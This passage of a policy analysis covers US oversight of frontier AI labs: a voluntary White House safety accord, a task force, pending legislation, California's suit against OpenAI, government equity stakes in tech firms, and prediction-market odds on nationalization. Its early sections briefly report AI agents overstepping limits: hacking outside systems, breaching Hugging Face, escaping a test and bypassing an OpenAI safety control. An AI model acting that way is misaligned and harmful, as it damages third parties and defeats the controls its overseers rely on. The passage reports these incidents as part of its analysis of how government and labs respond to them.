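Trump's case for the accord was mostly about growth and competition with China. He promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and said there was no second place in the race with China. The Associated Press reported that he told reporters the executives "understand that they have to self-police." His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

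A better argument for self-policing than Trump's is that the labs understand their models better than officials do and can change a safety procedure in a week, while a regulation can take years. They also have commercial reasons to be careful. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no law required it to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, pointed out that the freedom to innovate also helps companies improve safety.

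On the day of the signing, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the report explosive. If the report is accurate, part of OpenAI's problem was that executives ignored their own staff. An internal team wouldn't solve that problem by itself, though a board committee with its own auditor might.

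Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blamed the race between developers. He argued that they make unsafe decisions because the harm falls on the public, and that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that such incidents would have greater consequences as models improve.

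Several of the accord's practices were already in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), and the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed one of OpenAI's existing controls. The outside audit is probably the most valuable addition, because an auditor has less reason than an employee to protect a launch date. Its value depends on how much the auditor gets to see, which the accord lets the companies decide.

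Some industry leaders had wanted more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, signed the accord but called it only "a start." In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, but the White House turned that power down.

### A task force and the first deadlines

On October 4 Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, whose job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that experience may suit him to an accord modeled closely on corporate auditing.

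Another of the four is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic and was still calling it a supply-chain risk less than a month earlier. He now helps lead the body that follows up on the company's safety promises.

The task force and the six companies met on December 3, a little over nine weeks after the signing, and set the first deadlines. Each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is still no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

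It is unclear who chose the dates. Faisal describes the White House as telling the companies what to do, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that officials and company leaders agreed on the dates. Either way, the companies now have a schedule that officials can ask them about, which they didn't have in September.

Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor for a frontier lab, so some companies will probably hire evaluators they already work with. As of early December, no company appears to have announced its choice of auditor under the accord or published an audit. The January standards will matter more than which auditors the companies choose, because an audit against vague standards is easy to pass.

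### The FRONTIER Act and the antitrust problem

A bill in Congress could go further. Representative Jay Obernolte's Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its text is dated July 22, in the same month as the Hugging Face breach.

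The idea behind the bill predates the accident. Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already published a draft law on June 4 with twice-yearly audits for four labs, though the incidents may have won the idea more support. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December. If Congress made independent audits compulsory, the accord's third layer would become a federal duty that a lab could no longer avoid by declining to cooperate.

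Antitrust law is another obstacle to self-policing. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The law generally lets competitors share information about security flaws but bars agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promised to delay their next models until each had passed a safety test, a customer could sue them for conspiring to limit supply. Their legal risk would grow as their cooperation slowed AI development further.

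A proposed antitrust exemption for safety cooperation would reduce that risk. The president can't grant one by signing an accord, because private parties as well as the government can sue under the antitrust laws. Congress would have to pass it, and doesn't appear to have done so. (The Defense Production Act already offers some protection for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but the accord doesn't use it.)

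An exemption could shift control toward the companies or toward the government. If the companies could agree among themselves to hold back a model, they would gain a power that none of them has alone, and might use it to keep out smaller rivals. If officials had to approve each agreement, the government would gain a say over releases.

### California's lawsuit

The strongest legal pressure on OpenAI has come from the state of California, which sued the company on November 16. California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

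Signing the accord was voluntary, but OpenAI has to respond to the lawsuit. California's lawyers can seek internal documents, which might show who received the reported safety warnings and what they did about them. A judgment or settlement could also require the company to change its testing. The allegations are unproven, though, and the case could take years.

The lawsuit reduces OpenAI's autonomy without giving the federal government more control over the company. It also conflicts with the administration's campaign against state AI rules. A federal law that overrides state AI laws might not stop a case like this one if the claims rest on general negligence or business conduct rules, which apply to every company.

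### Did the accidents bring the state in?

After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the federal government responded with a voluntary accord. It had acted much more forcefully in June, when it imposed export controls on Fable over a flaw with no known victim.

Part of the explanation is legal. Officials could argue that giving foreigners access to Fable was an export, but that argument doesn't fit well when an agent escapes from a test in the United States. In federal hacking cases, prosecutors generally have to show that a person intended the intrusion, which is difficult if an agent went beyond its instructions. The rest is a matter of choice. Trump could have backed the FRONTIER Act or asked Congress to require incident reports, but on the day of the accord he promised not to limit AI development.

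It is too early to reject the prediction altogether. Even though people had died, Congress took about eight months after the poisonings began to pass the drug law. A worse AI accident might lead Congress to pass a law quickly, especially now that six companies have endorsed the outline of one.

So far, the incidents have led the White House to supervise the labs' promises more closely, but the accord leaves the labs in charge of their own safety. The main attempt to compel a lab to answer for the accidents comes from California.

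## Government shares in AI and chip companies

In an interview with TIME (2026) on September 28, 2026, the day before he announced the accord, Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier labs. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

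The federal government already owns stakes in many companies. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The terms matter more than the size, and Trump's deals with Intel, U.S. Steel and Nvidia had very different terms.

### Intel, U.S. Steel and Nvidia

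Intel was due to receive federal grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In August 2025 Trump used the unpaid grants to buy shares in the company instead. He later described the bargain to CNBC: "I can solve your problem, but I want 10% of the company" (Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office, 7.2.26* (2026)). Weeks before the deal, he had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged conflicts of interest with China, but changed his mind after they met.

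The Commerce Department agreed to pay $8.9 billion for up to 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9 percent of the company, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). Of that money, $5.7 billion comes from Intel's main grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The department receives the Secure Enclave shares only as it makes those payments.

The government owns nearly 10 percent of Intel but gave up most of the power to challenge management that a stake of that size usually brings. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote as the board recommends on nominees and proposals, except in a few cases, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

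This makes Intel's board harder to outvote. If all shares were voted, opposing shareholders would need about 55 percent of the shares the government doesn't own to win a majority. Intel told investors that the arrangement would reduce other stockholders' influence.

The government also has leverage over Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies as well as for Intel. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each until August 2030. In May 2026 the government's stake in Intel was worth more than $50 billion, according to Malay Mail (2026), which implies a share price of roughly $115. Intel could still sell the foundry business, but the government could then buy shares far below that price, at a large cost to Intel's other shareholders.

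U.S. Steel is nearly the opposite case. In June 2025 Trump approved its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel on condition that the government receive a golden share, a single share with almost no financial value, for which it paid nothing. Under the terms of that share, the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut promised investments, or close plants before agreed dates. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration objected.

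The government collects money from Nvidia without owning any of the company. In 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, and that December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials collect the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The government would get this share whether or not Nvidia made a profit. It has no vote in the company, and its influence over the sales comes from export licensing, which it already had.

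| Company | What the government owns | What it earns | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 9.9% | Any rise in the share price | Very little by voting, but it can buy cheap shares if Intel gives up its foundry business |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | Nothing | Can block plant closures and other listed decisions |
| Nvidia | Nothing | 15%, later 25%, of certain sales to China | Nothing under the revenue deal |

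Trump prefers to talk about the profit. He told CNBC that the government had made about $70 billion and "really had no investment" in Intel, which is true only if the $8.9 billion counts as money already given away. The gain is only on paper until the government sells. In Fortune's *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump* (Shontell, 2026), he regrets asking for only 10 percent. He also told the magazine that he thought the government could sell slowly over time. The government's agreement with Intel barred any sale for the first year and now allows only large offerings that a group of banks sells to many investors.

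The government's stakes in quantum computing companies, from May 2026, brought its shareholding closer to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, and names IBM and GlobalFoundries as examples of the quantum companies. IBM also develops AI models, though it isn't one of the main frontier labs. A quantum computing investment wouldn't give officials a say over IBM's AI models unless the terms included one.

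### How Trump influenced Nvidia without shares

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after revelations about his relationships with a suspected Chinese spy and at least one employee. On November 17 the company's chairman told investors that it did not intend to bring him back. Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

In between, Trump and his officials lobbied for Huang. Trump reportedly joined a board meeting by telephone (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*), and he told CNBC, "I convinced them." Nvidia acknowledged that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and had relied on it to conclude that Huang posed no security risk.

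According to Osmonbekov, Trump said he had promised Nvidia's directors that if they took Huang back, federal officials would not penalize Nvidia over any suspected breaches of export or securities law. An ordinary shareholder couldn't have made that promise. The directors also had a commercial reason to agree, since Nvidia's share price had been falling and it jumped by more than 30 percent on the news. Even so, Trump had more influence over who runs Nvidia, where the government has no known stake, than the government's shares in Intel would give it over who runs Intel.

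### Proposals for the frontier labs

The idea of federal shares in the labs came partly from the industry. Altman lobbied for it privately, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give citizens a stake in AI's growth. Axios reported that some industry leaders thought AI would be less unpopular if all Americans shared in the wealth it creates.

On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, which would come far closer to nationalization than anything Altman or Trump has suggested. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take board seats and pay dividends to the public. If the fund owned half of a lab, no shareholder vote could pass without its support.

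On June 5, 2026, reporters asked Trump about stakes in AI companies, and he first talked about Intel. When they pressed him, he described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public." The transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 6.5.26* (2026) shows how little he had settled. Asked whether Americans would get dividends, he replied, "We'll see." He said he had spoken with all the companies and expected them at the White House, probably the following week.

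He also did not say who would own the shares. If the government gave each American a few shares in OpenAI, the votes would be spread among millions of people who would rarely agree or vote. If a federal fund kept the shares, whoever ran the fund would control the votes.

David Sacks had attacked Sanders's plan that morning, warning that nationalizing AI would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. His objection applies much more to a fund that owns half the shares and has board seats than to a small stake without votes. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, expected the public to go further than Trump, and said he had been warning other technology executives for six months that the government would nationalize them.

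#### OpenAI's 5 percent

In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as a discussion, while later reports call it an offer. The difference matters because a company can discuss a stake without approval from its board or investors.

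CNBC asked Trump on July 2 whether the report was true and whether he would like other companies to do the same. He retold the story of the Intel deal and neither confirmed nor denied the report.

Anthropic had not made a similar proposal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported a few days later that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake, and Stan notes that both denied discussing one. The denials seem to conflict with Trump's statement in June that he had spoken with all of the companies, although he may have meant conversations about AI in general. They concerned only Anthropic, so they don't contradict the report about OpenAI.

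By the TIME interview, Trump had been discussing the idea in public for almost four months, but he still gave no percentage, method or date. He praised the Intel deal, which he said had made about $60 billion, and mentioned the government's cut of Nvidia's sales. He repeated his objection to regulation, which he said could put companies out of business, but warned that labs whose agents breached government systems could face penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them."

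As of early December 2026, no frontier lab or federal agency appears to have announced a government stake in a lab. Osmonbekov's survey of the administration's corporate deals, published on November 28, doesn't list one either.

#### Paying for the shares

The government would find it harder to make a deal like Intel's with a frontier AI lab. Congress had already approved Intel's grants, so Trump could ask for shares in return for money the company was expecting. Frontier labs have no comparable grants pending, so buying a large stake in one would need new money from Congress.

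A gift would avoid that problem. But Congress would still have to approve payments to the public from any money that reached the Treasury, and the companies' other shareholders might object to giving away billions of dollars.

OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss in 2026, according to The Information. Lichtenberg calls a government stake in companies that lose this much money "a bailout in a blazer." That description would be fair if the government bought new shares, because OpenAI could spend the proceeds. A donated stake would bring OpenAI no cash, but it might still make borrowing cheaper, since lenders could expect the government to protect a company it partly owned. OpenAI would then get some of the benefit of the federal backstop that Sacks ruled out in 2025.

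### What 5 percent of OpenAI would buy

In September 2026 reports put OpenAI's value at $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth

0.05 × $1.4 trillion = $70 billion.

Shared equally among about 340 million Americans, that is a little over $200 each. OpenAI would have to become many times more valuable for this partnership to make people rich, as Trump had said a partnership would. People also couldn't spend the money until the fund sold shares or OpenAI paid dividends, and OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon because of its large losses.

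The same $70 billion could come with very different powers:

| Decision at OpenAI | Shares without votes | 5% of ordinary votes | A veto over listed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | No say | Almost no say | Could block a choice if the list covers directors |
| Selling or merging the company | No say | Could decide a close vote | Could block it if listed |
| Moving data centers abroad | No say | No vote, because managers decide | Could block it if listed |
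| Releasing a new model | No say | No vote, because managers decide | Could block it if listed |
| Accepting the Pentagon's terms | No say | No vote, because managers decide | Could block a contract but not force OpenAI to sign one |

Even if its shares carried no votes, the government could still pressure OpenAI by threatening to sell them. Selling $70 billion of stock quickly would probably push the price down and hurt OpenAI's managers and investors. It would also hurt the government, so officials couldn't use the threat often.

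Ordinary voting rights would give the government only limited additional control. Shareholders normally vote on directors, mergers and changes to a company's charter, and leave decisions about products to managers. OpenAI's shareholders have even less say, because under the structure the company adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. The government's votes would matter mainly in a close contest. For example, if a merger needed a majority of all shares, and holders of 48 percent supported it while holders of 47 percent opposed it, the government's 5 percent would decide the outcome. If the government signed terms like those in its Intel deal, however, it would have to vote as the board recommended.

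A veto is much more powerful than a 5 percent stake and doesn't require one. Officials could attach a veto to a single share, as they did with U.S. Steel. A veto over the release of new models would give the state command over releases, even if its share was worth one dollar. The veto wouldn't affect AI if it covered only the company's name and headquarters.

Even a veto over releases wouldn't let officials tell OpenAI what to train, though they could try to influence it by holding up a profitable model until the company agreed to build something else. The Commerce Department's control over Fable in June was similar, because Anthropic made promises about future models before officials restored access. With a permanent veto, officials wouldn't need to find a legal argument each time.

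### Regulating a company while profiting from it

Owning shares in a company could make a government a more lenient regulator, because it earns money when the company does well. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and such a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help AI companies grow.

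Officials who find a dangerous flaw in a new OpenAI model might want to delay its release for three months. If the delay lowered OpenAI's value by 2 percent, the company would lose $28 billion in value, including $1.4 billion from the government's 5 percent stake. The delay might be worth far more than that to the public if it prevented an attack, but nobody could measure that benefit, while newspapers could report the government's loss the same afternoon.

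A good counterargument is that the government already profits from successful companies through its 21 percent tax on corporate profits. Over time, it could collect more in tax from a profitable OpenAI than it would earn from a 5 percent stake, and few people think corporate tax makes safety regulation impossible.

The tax applies to every profitable company, so officials gain little by helping one lab at another's expense. Government shares in a single lab would give them a reason to favor it. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, blacklisting Anthropic could raise the value of the government's investment. Altman's idea of a 5 percent share from every leading company would mostly remove this problem, but the government would still have an interest in protecting the biggest labs from startups and from rules that cost all those labs money.

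Trump often quotes the government's profit on its Intel shares, which makes the conflict worse, because a president who wants credit for a rising share price will find it harder to approve a decision that lowers it. His comments show that he pays attention to the profit, but they aren't evidence that the government has gone easy on Intel.

Government shareholding could also create a conflict of interest at the Commerce Department. The department signed the Intel agreement and holds the shares, and it also issues export licenses and runs CAISI. If it held the OpenAI stake too, the same cabinet secretary would be responsible for testing OpenAI's models, deciding whether to restrict them, and managing $70 billion of the company's stock. Congress could reduce the conflict by putting the shares in an independent fund without voting rights, but this wouldn't remove it, because the president would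 still know what the fund owned.

The US government already has a financial interest in some of the Nvidia sales it regulates. Officials decide whether the company's chips are too dangerous to sell to China, and the Treasury earns a quarter of the revenue from certain chips if they approve the sale. Refusing a license for $4 billion of those chips would cost the government $1 billion.

The conflict of interest can also be personal. Trump's investment accounts bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia stock in September, two months before he intervened for Huang. He had told CNBC in July that he doesn't manage these investments and that large Wall Street firms choose them. *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (DeHaven, 2026) cites a ProPublica report that a White House adviser pushed the Pentagon to make a deal with Vulcan Elements, a magnet producer backed by Donald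 Trump Jr.'s venture firm. The Pentagon later proposed a $620 million loan to the company.

DeHaven writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes government shareholdings in general, but his point about combining roles is hard to dismiss. Pentagon officials who buy from a company, write its security rules and own its shares have reasons beyond defense to keep it in business.

### The Senate's limits on the Pentagon

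The Pentagon had taken stakes worth more than $1 billion by June 2026, including $400 million in a rare-earths producer and $1 billion in a rocket-motor business belonging to L3Harris, a defense contractor. The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in its defense bill for fiscal 2027. Its main provisions, according to DeHaven and Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026), are:

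- Only the Office of Strategic Capital, which until now has mainly made loans, could buy shares for the Pentagon. It could invest only in critical minerals, materials and chemicals, and in batteries.
- It could put no more than $500 million into one company, and provide no more than 40 percent of the total equity invested in it.
- The Pentagon could not own more than half of a company, and could not hold board seats or votes.
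- The office would have to brief Congress on each proposed deal, then wait 15 business days before making a binding agreement, or 30 if the investment was $50 million or more.

The committee would start the office with $250 million, which appropriators would still have to approve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026).

These limits would keep the Pentagon from buying a stake in a frontier lab, because AI is not on the list of permitted industries. Even if it were, $500 million would buy less than 0.04 percent of OpenAI. The ban on votes would also prevent the Pentagon from using an investment to gain control.

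But the provisions apply only to the Pentagon. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, so the bill would not stop Trump from using that department for a deal with OpenAI. A separate House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would cover some other agencies. When agencies invest through the act's fund, it would keep the government's combined ownership below 15 percent and require them to sell when commercially feasible. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would fit under that cap, but an agency could invest only if the company couldn't raise private money on reasonable terms, and OpenAI has not had that problem.

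DeHaven mainly objects that both bills would give the government permanent authority to own shares, when Congress could have stopped the practice. He has a point about the Pentagon, whose lending office now has no explicit power to buy shares. But the administration has made dozens of investments without such a law, and rules against board seats and votes would be better than none. By early December, the Senate's limits were still a proposal.

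For now, this case is evidence of lab autonomy, because the government has no known stake in a frontier lab and one of the labs made the 5 percent proposal. A stake would be evidence of state command only if it included a veto over what a lab trains or releases.

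## Prediction-market odds on nationalization and government stakes

Several websites let people bet on or forecast whether the US government will take over an AI company or acquire part of one. Their odds of a takeover by the end of the decade have mostly been between 20 and 50 percent, which is high given that Trump said in September 2026 that he would not do it. But very little money has backed those odds, and the contracts define a takeover in different ways.

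### How a price becomes a probability

A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it costs 40 cents, a buyer breaks even on average when the event has a 40 percent chance, so 40 percent is the implied probability. People who think the true chance is higher buy and those who think it is lower sell, which moves the price. PredictMarketCap describes the resulting price as the combined opinion of people who risk real money.

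In the spring of 2026, a bet that the government would take control of an AI company cost 40 cents on Kalshi, a US exchange, and a bet against it cost 62 cents, according to Octagon AI. Betting on a takeover made sense only for someone who put the chance above 40 percent, and betting against it only for someone who put it below 38 percent. The implied probability was therefore between 38 and 40 percent.

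In a busy market, people correct wrong prices because they can profit by doing so, but this doesn't work if hardly anyone is trading. In mid-May 2026, the implied chance of a federal stake in Anthropic was 18 percent on Polymarket's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* A day later it was 35 percent, but the total ever traded on that contract was still $899. The price had changed without a single trade, probably because someone had changed or withdrawn an offer.

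Most prediction-market money is bet on subjects other than government control of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the markets trade billions of dollars a month, but sports make up 81 percent of Kalshi's volume. A Polymarket contract on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week drew $686,000, about 600 times what traders had put by mid-May into the contract on a federal stake in OpenAI.

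Distant deadlines cause a different error. Suppose a takeover within three years has a 3 percent chance, but the contract costs 10 cents. A trader who spots the mistake can bet against a takeover for 90 cents and get back 97 cents on average. That is a return of about 2.5 percent a year, which may be less than a government bond pays. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, the trader has little reason to make the bet, and the price stays too high.

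### Contracts on a government takeover

Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus are the three main sites with questions about a takeover, and only Kalshi uses real money for them. Manifold lets users bet with a play currency called mana. Its most detailed contract is *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, and it also has *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* and *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts and takes no bets. Its two most relevant questions are *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025).

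| Site | What settles the question as yes | Deadline | Latest odds | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | "Operational control" of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% (spring 2026) | 419 contracts |
| Manifold | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company | January 1, 2030 | 47% (September 2025) | 9 traders |
| Manifold | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company | January 1, 2030 | 78% (September 2025) | The same 9 |
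| Manifold | Federal ownership or control of a major AI lab | Before 2029 | 23% (September 2025) | 9 traders |
| Manifold | "Functional control" of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% (April 2026) | 4 traders |
| Metaculus | Control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 23% (June 2026) | 111 forecasters |
| Metaculus | A formal federal veto over the deployment of frontier AI | Before 2028 | 10% (June 2025) | 18 forecasters |

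The 419 Kalshi contracts would have cost about $168 in total at 40 cents each, so sharp price swings are not surprising. The price fell from 43 to 34 percent on April 16 and returned to 43 percent two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. Octagon AI also wrote in its summary that the market expected a government takeover, but a price of 40 cents means traders thought a takeover was less likely than not. The words "or project" also make the contract easier to satisfy. It might pay out if officials took charge of one joint program with a small AI company, even if every frontier lab stayed independent.

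Manifold's definitions are much more detailed. Hard nationalization means that the government acquires a majority of a company's shares and votes, or controls it comprehensively, for example by making its staff federal employees, choosing its executives and owning its research. For soft nationalization, the government must impose at least one measure from two of these three groups:

- **Management:** permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, two or more voting board seats, or federal approval of executives.
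- **Operations:** licenses for large training runs, approval of foreign customers or big contracts, compulsory security clearances for some researchers, or cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's, among others.
- **Finance:** shares with a veto over major decisions, more than 25 percent of the votes, or a cap on investors' profits or compulsory profit-sharing.

The 78 percent is a poor guide to how likely state command is. A lab with government liaisons and strict federal cybersecurity rules would count as softly nationalized, even if it still decided for itself what to train and release. Requiring a federal license for every large training run would give the state command over the most important decision a lab makes, but if Congress did nothing else, the contract would settle as no because licensing falls into only one group.

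The same contract has separate odds for each company. Traders put the chance of hard nationalization at 30 percent for xAI, 25 percent for Anthropic, 21 percent for OpenAI, 19 percent for Google DeepMind and 39 percent for some other frontier company. If these were independent risks, the chance that the government would nationalize at least one of them would be

1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.79 × 0.81 × 0.61) = about 80 percent.

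The actual price for "any" company was 47 percent. The gap would make sense if traders believed that a government willing to seize one lab would probably seize several. It could also mean that nobody had checked the prices against each other. Only one new trader had joined since a June 2025 copy of the Manifold page, and the total traded was 8,274 mana, less than the combined amount that nine new users get for free.

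The Anthropic contract shows how hard it is to define control. It would settle as yes if the government gained the power to override the company's leadership on the "development, or deployment of AI models." Traders put the odds of this at 14 percent. Two months later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to block foreigners from using Fable. That overrode a deployment decision, but the contract would probably still settle as no because it excludes regulatory compliance and ordinary legal enforcement.

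Metaculus has the largest group of participants. Its forecast of a takeover before 2029 rose only from 20 percent in November 2025 to 23 percent in June 2026, although the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in between. Traders' estimates of Anthropic's value also fell after the blacklisting but recovered within days, according to Astral Codex Ten. Kalshi's 40 percent covers one more year. If the risk were the same every year, adding that year would raise the Metaculus forecast to about 31 percent, so the later deadline accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two forecasts.

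Odds can also fall because a market is closer to its deadline, even if traders are no less worried. A Motley Fool article reposted by Webull notes that the odds of the government nationalizing SpaceX, xAI's owner, by January 2027 fell from about 11 percent in August 2025 to about 4 percent in July 2026. About two-thirds of the time had run out by then, so a steady risk that started at 11 percent would also have dropped to about 4 percent.

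### Contracts on a federal stake

Polymarket's contract on federal stakes covers 18 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It pays out for a company if the federal government acquires equity in it, or signs a binding agreement to do so, by December 31, 2026. The rules, reproduced in Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?*, set no minimum size and don't require voting rights, so a tiny holding of nonvoting shares would count. Shares held by a federal sovereign wealth fund would also count, but those held by private persons would not. If Trump carried out his idea of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, and Americans owned the shares directly, the contract could settle as no. If traders dispute a result, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide it.

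The odds for OpenAI moved a great deal in the summer of 2026:

| Date | Implied probability | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 18 | 13% | No trades in the previous 24 hours |
| Early June | From 18% to 64% in three days | Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies' stock on June 2, and Trump talked about a partnership on June 5 |
| Mid-June | About 20% | No agreement had followed |
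| Mid-July | 16% | OpenAI's 5 percent idea had become public on July 2 |

Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports the jump and presents it as traders collectively changing their minds about an idea that had seemed fringe. The trading figures make that doubtful. Traders had put $1,150 into Polymarket's OpenAI contract by mid-May, and two months later Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* still gave a rounded total of about $1,000. If the jump happened on Polymarket, at most a few hundred dollars changed hands while the odds more than tripled and then collapsed. The 64 percent may instead come from a similar contract on another exchange, because Prediction Hunt's version of the question ends in "before 2027" and differs slightly from Polymarket's.

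There were good reasons for the odds to fall again. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% on Bipartisan Push for US Ownership* (2026) pointed out that Sanders and Trump wanted very different things, and their plans could cancel each other out in Congress. Its other argument, that the government had never completed a deal for a stake in a technology company in under seven months, is weaker because Trump's Intel deal took only weeks, though Congress had already approved the money.

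The July odds are harder to explain. News that OpenAI itself was suggesting a government stake should have raised them, but by mid-July they were lower than in mid-June. Traders may have noticed that the talks were "very preliminary," as a source put it in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), or they may not have been paying attention. At about the same time, the odds of a government stake in GlobalFoundries were only 63.5 percent on Accrue, even though the government had announced that investment in May, along with others in quantum computing. Perhaps traders doubted that the announcement was binding enough to meet the market's rules.

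The latest available price, from mid-July, is 16 percent. If the risk had been steady since, that would have fallen to about 3 percent by December 5, with 26 days left. Trump's "I might" in September could justify a slightly higher figure. The contract will settle as no unless OpenAI and the government sign a binding agreement before the end of December.

#### Reading Kalshi's longer contracts

Kalshi has contracts on federal stakes of at least 1 percent in OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 their prices implied a chance of roughly 20 percent by January 2027, 35 percent by January 2028 and 48 percent by January 2029.

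It would be natural to subtract 20 from 35 and conclude that a stake had a 15 percent chance of happening in 2027. That is right as seen from August 2026. But someone who reaches January 2027 without a stake needs a different number. Of 100 possible futures, 20 have dropped out because a stake came earlier. Of the remaining 80, a stake comes during 2027 in 15:

(35 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 15/80 = about 19 percent.

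The same calculation for 2028 gives 13/65, or 20 percent. So traders saw about the same chance of a stake in each full year, but they also saw a 20 percent chance in just the last few months of 2026, perhaps because they expected a deal soon after the summer's headlines. If there is no deal by January 2027 and nothing else changes their minds, their odds of a stake by January 2029 should fall from 48 percent to 28/80, or 35 percent.

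All of this treats the prices as more exact than they are, because traders had put only tiny sums into these contracts.

Manifold has a play-money contract with a higher bar, which would settle as yes if an Intel-style deal gave the government a stake of more than 5 percent. Traders could dispute the outcome if the stake were exactly 5 percent, the amount Altman floated. A possible bailout drew far more interest. Struct counted 522 traders and $106,000 in a Polymarket contract on whether the government would guarantee debt for OpenAI's infrastructure by June 30, 2026.

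### Forecasts of who will build the most advanced AI

The most informative forecast separates the forms government involvement could take. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gathered six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They gave participants historical data on whether governments or private companies had led comparable projects, such as the atomic bomb and the computer. Participants then estimated who would build the first AI above a very high level of capability, assuming it was built in the United States by 2035.

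On average they gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance:

| Form of the project | Chance |
|---|---|
| A consortium led by the government | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A nationalized company | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

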